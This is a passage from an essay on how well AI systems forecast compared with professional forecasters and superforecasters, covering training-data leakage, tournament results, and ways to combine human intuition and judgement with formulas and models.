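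Past questions are useful for training a model only if it has not had access to the answers. The answers may have been in its original training text, or may appear in an article that a search engine has misdated. Instructing the model to ignore them does not solve the problem. The same review describes a test in which models told to pretend they did not know an answer had a 52% gap in their Brier scores. It also reports that one model appeared to beat a human crowd on 177 past questions, but the result did not hold up on a different set.

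Avoiding leaks is especially hard for long-range questions. If a model's training text ends in January 2026, then in December 2026 developers can safely test it only on outcomes from the past 11 months. To test ten-year forecasts the same way, they would need a model trained entirely on text from before December 2016 and would have to keep later documents out of its searches. Even then, the outcomes would all come from the same few years.

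Developers could instead train a model on a proxy, but it may learn to predict the proxy rather than the outcome. The Metaculus review describes how researchers revised a model's instructions by comparing its forecasts with those of the platform's human crowd. The revised instructions brought its forecasts closer to the crowd's, but in a live tournament the model averaged 2.76 points per question with them and 4.71 with the original instructions.

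Live tournaments avoid leaks because nobody knows the answers yet. Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best AI systems, which it calls bots, with ten professional forecasters. The scores in the table come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well.

| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals | Professionals significantly ahead |
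|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as professional forecasters on short-range questions, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer tournament. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people, changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he notes that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus tournament that August.

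The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that in April 2026, superforecasters scored 70.9 on the benchmark's accuracy index and the best AI system scored 67.9. By July, several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to adjust for differences between the questions. It planned a new round with them for autumn 2026.

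Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters on ForecastBench had worked largely alone, with few chances to update their forecasts. It also argues that AI systems may be repeating the market prices they see. *The Copier Line* gives this second objection some support. It found that, by 11 August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market price it was given, after allowing for the number of tests. But this was also true of the superforecasters, so it is no reason to prefer them to the best AI systems.

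Some AI systems may already be beating markets. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports that one company's founders were beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's direction. Alexander believes them but accepts that the result could be luck. If luck had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points a year, an advantage that large would normally reach a t-statistic of 2 in about a year and a half. However, founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about their results, so the reported results are a biased sample.

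None of these comparisons tests forecasts five or ten years ahead. The 297 questions in the spring tournament all resolved between January and May 2026, according to Metaculus. Language models may also forecast well over longer horizons, since they can quickly look up how often similar things have happened, but their short-range skill, like that of superforecasters, may not carry over. Models also go out of date. In one test that the Metaculus review cites, performance on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as the training text aged.

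### The case for keeping intuition

Defenders of intuition argue that people can notice when a case is unlike those a formula was built on. A formula that rates a company by its sales and profits will still rate it highly after the police arrest its chief executive for faking both. Klein considers the ability to recognise an unfamiliar situation a mark of expertise, and Kahneman and Klein note that some doctors can tell when a patient's symptoms fit no known category. But investors can find something unusual about almost any company, and if they overrule the formula whenever a case feels special, they bring back the inconsistency it was meant to remove. A firm could ask them to record every exception and the formula's rating, and later compare the results.

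People may also use cues that nobody has recorded. A formula based on the medical literature, for example, would have left out some of the signs that the neonatal nurses used. Goldberg's clinicians could not use such cues, because they saw only the test results that went into the models. His experiment therefore does not show that a formula would beat a clinician who had met the patient.

The earlier example shows how useful an investor's unrecorded cues would need to be. The two recorded cues left 27% of the variation in the investor's ratings unexplained. If this leftover part has a correlation of e with ten-year results, the correlation for the investor's ratings becomes

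0.20 + √0.27 × e.

This exceeds the model of the investor (0.23) if e is above about 0.07, but it exceeds equal weights (0.35) only if e is above about 0.30. So an investor with even slightly useful hunches could do better than a model of their own judgments, but would need much better hunches to beat equal weights. The firm can also add the investor's overall rating to the formula as another cue, much as Kahneman's interviewers added a final impression to their six scores.

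Defenders also worry that people will lose their skills if they leave judgements to a machine. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence of automation bias, the tendency to become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. This matters because they think people must supervise algorithms and notice when conditions change. The evidence concerns attention rather than lasting loss of skill, but an analyst who always accepts the machine's answer gets no practice at producing their own. Blohm and colleagues also mention that working with algorithms might prevent people from learning.

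A firm can instead combine an analyst's judgement with a model's. The Metaculus review describes an experiment with 991 people in which help from a language model made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. Analysts can protect their own judgement by writing down a forecast before seeing the model's. The firm can then score the analyst's forecast, the model's and the average of the two on the same interim outcomes, and will notice if the analyst has started to copy the model.
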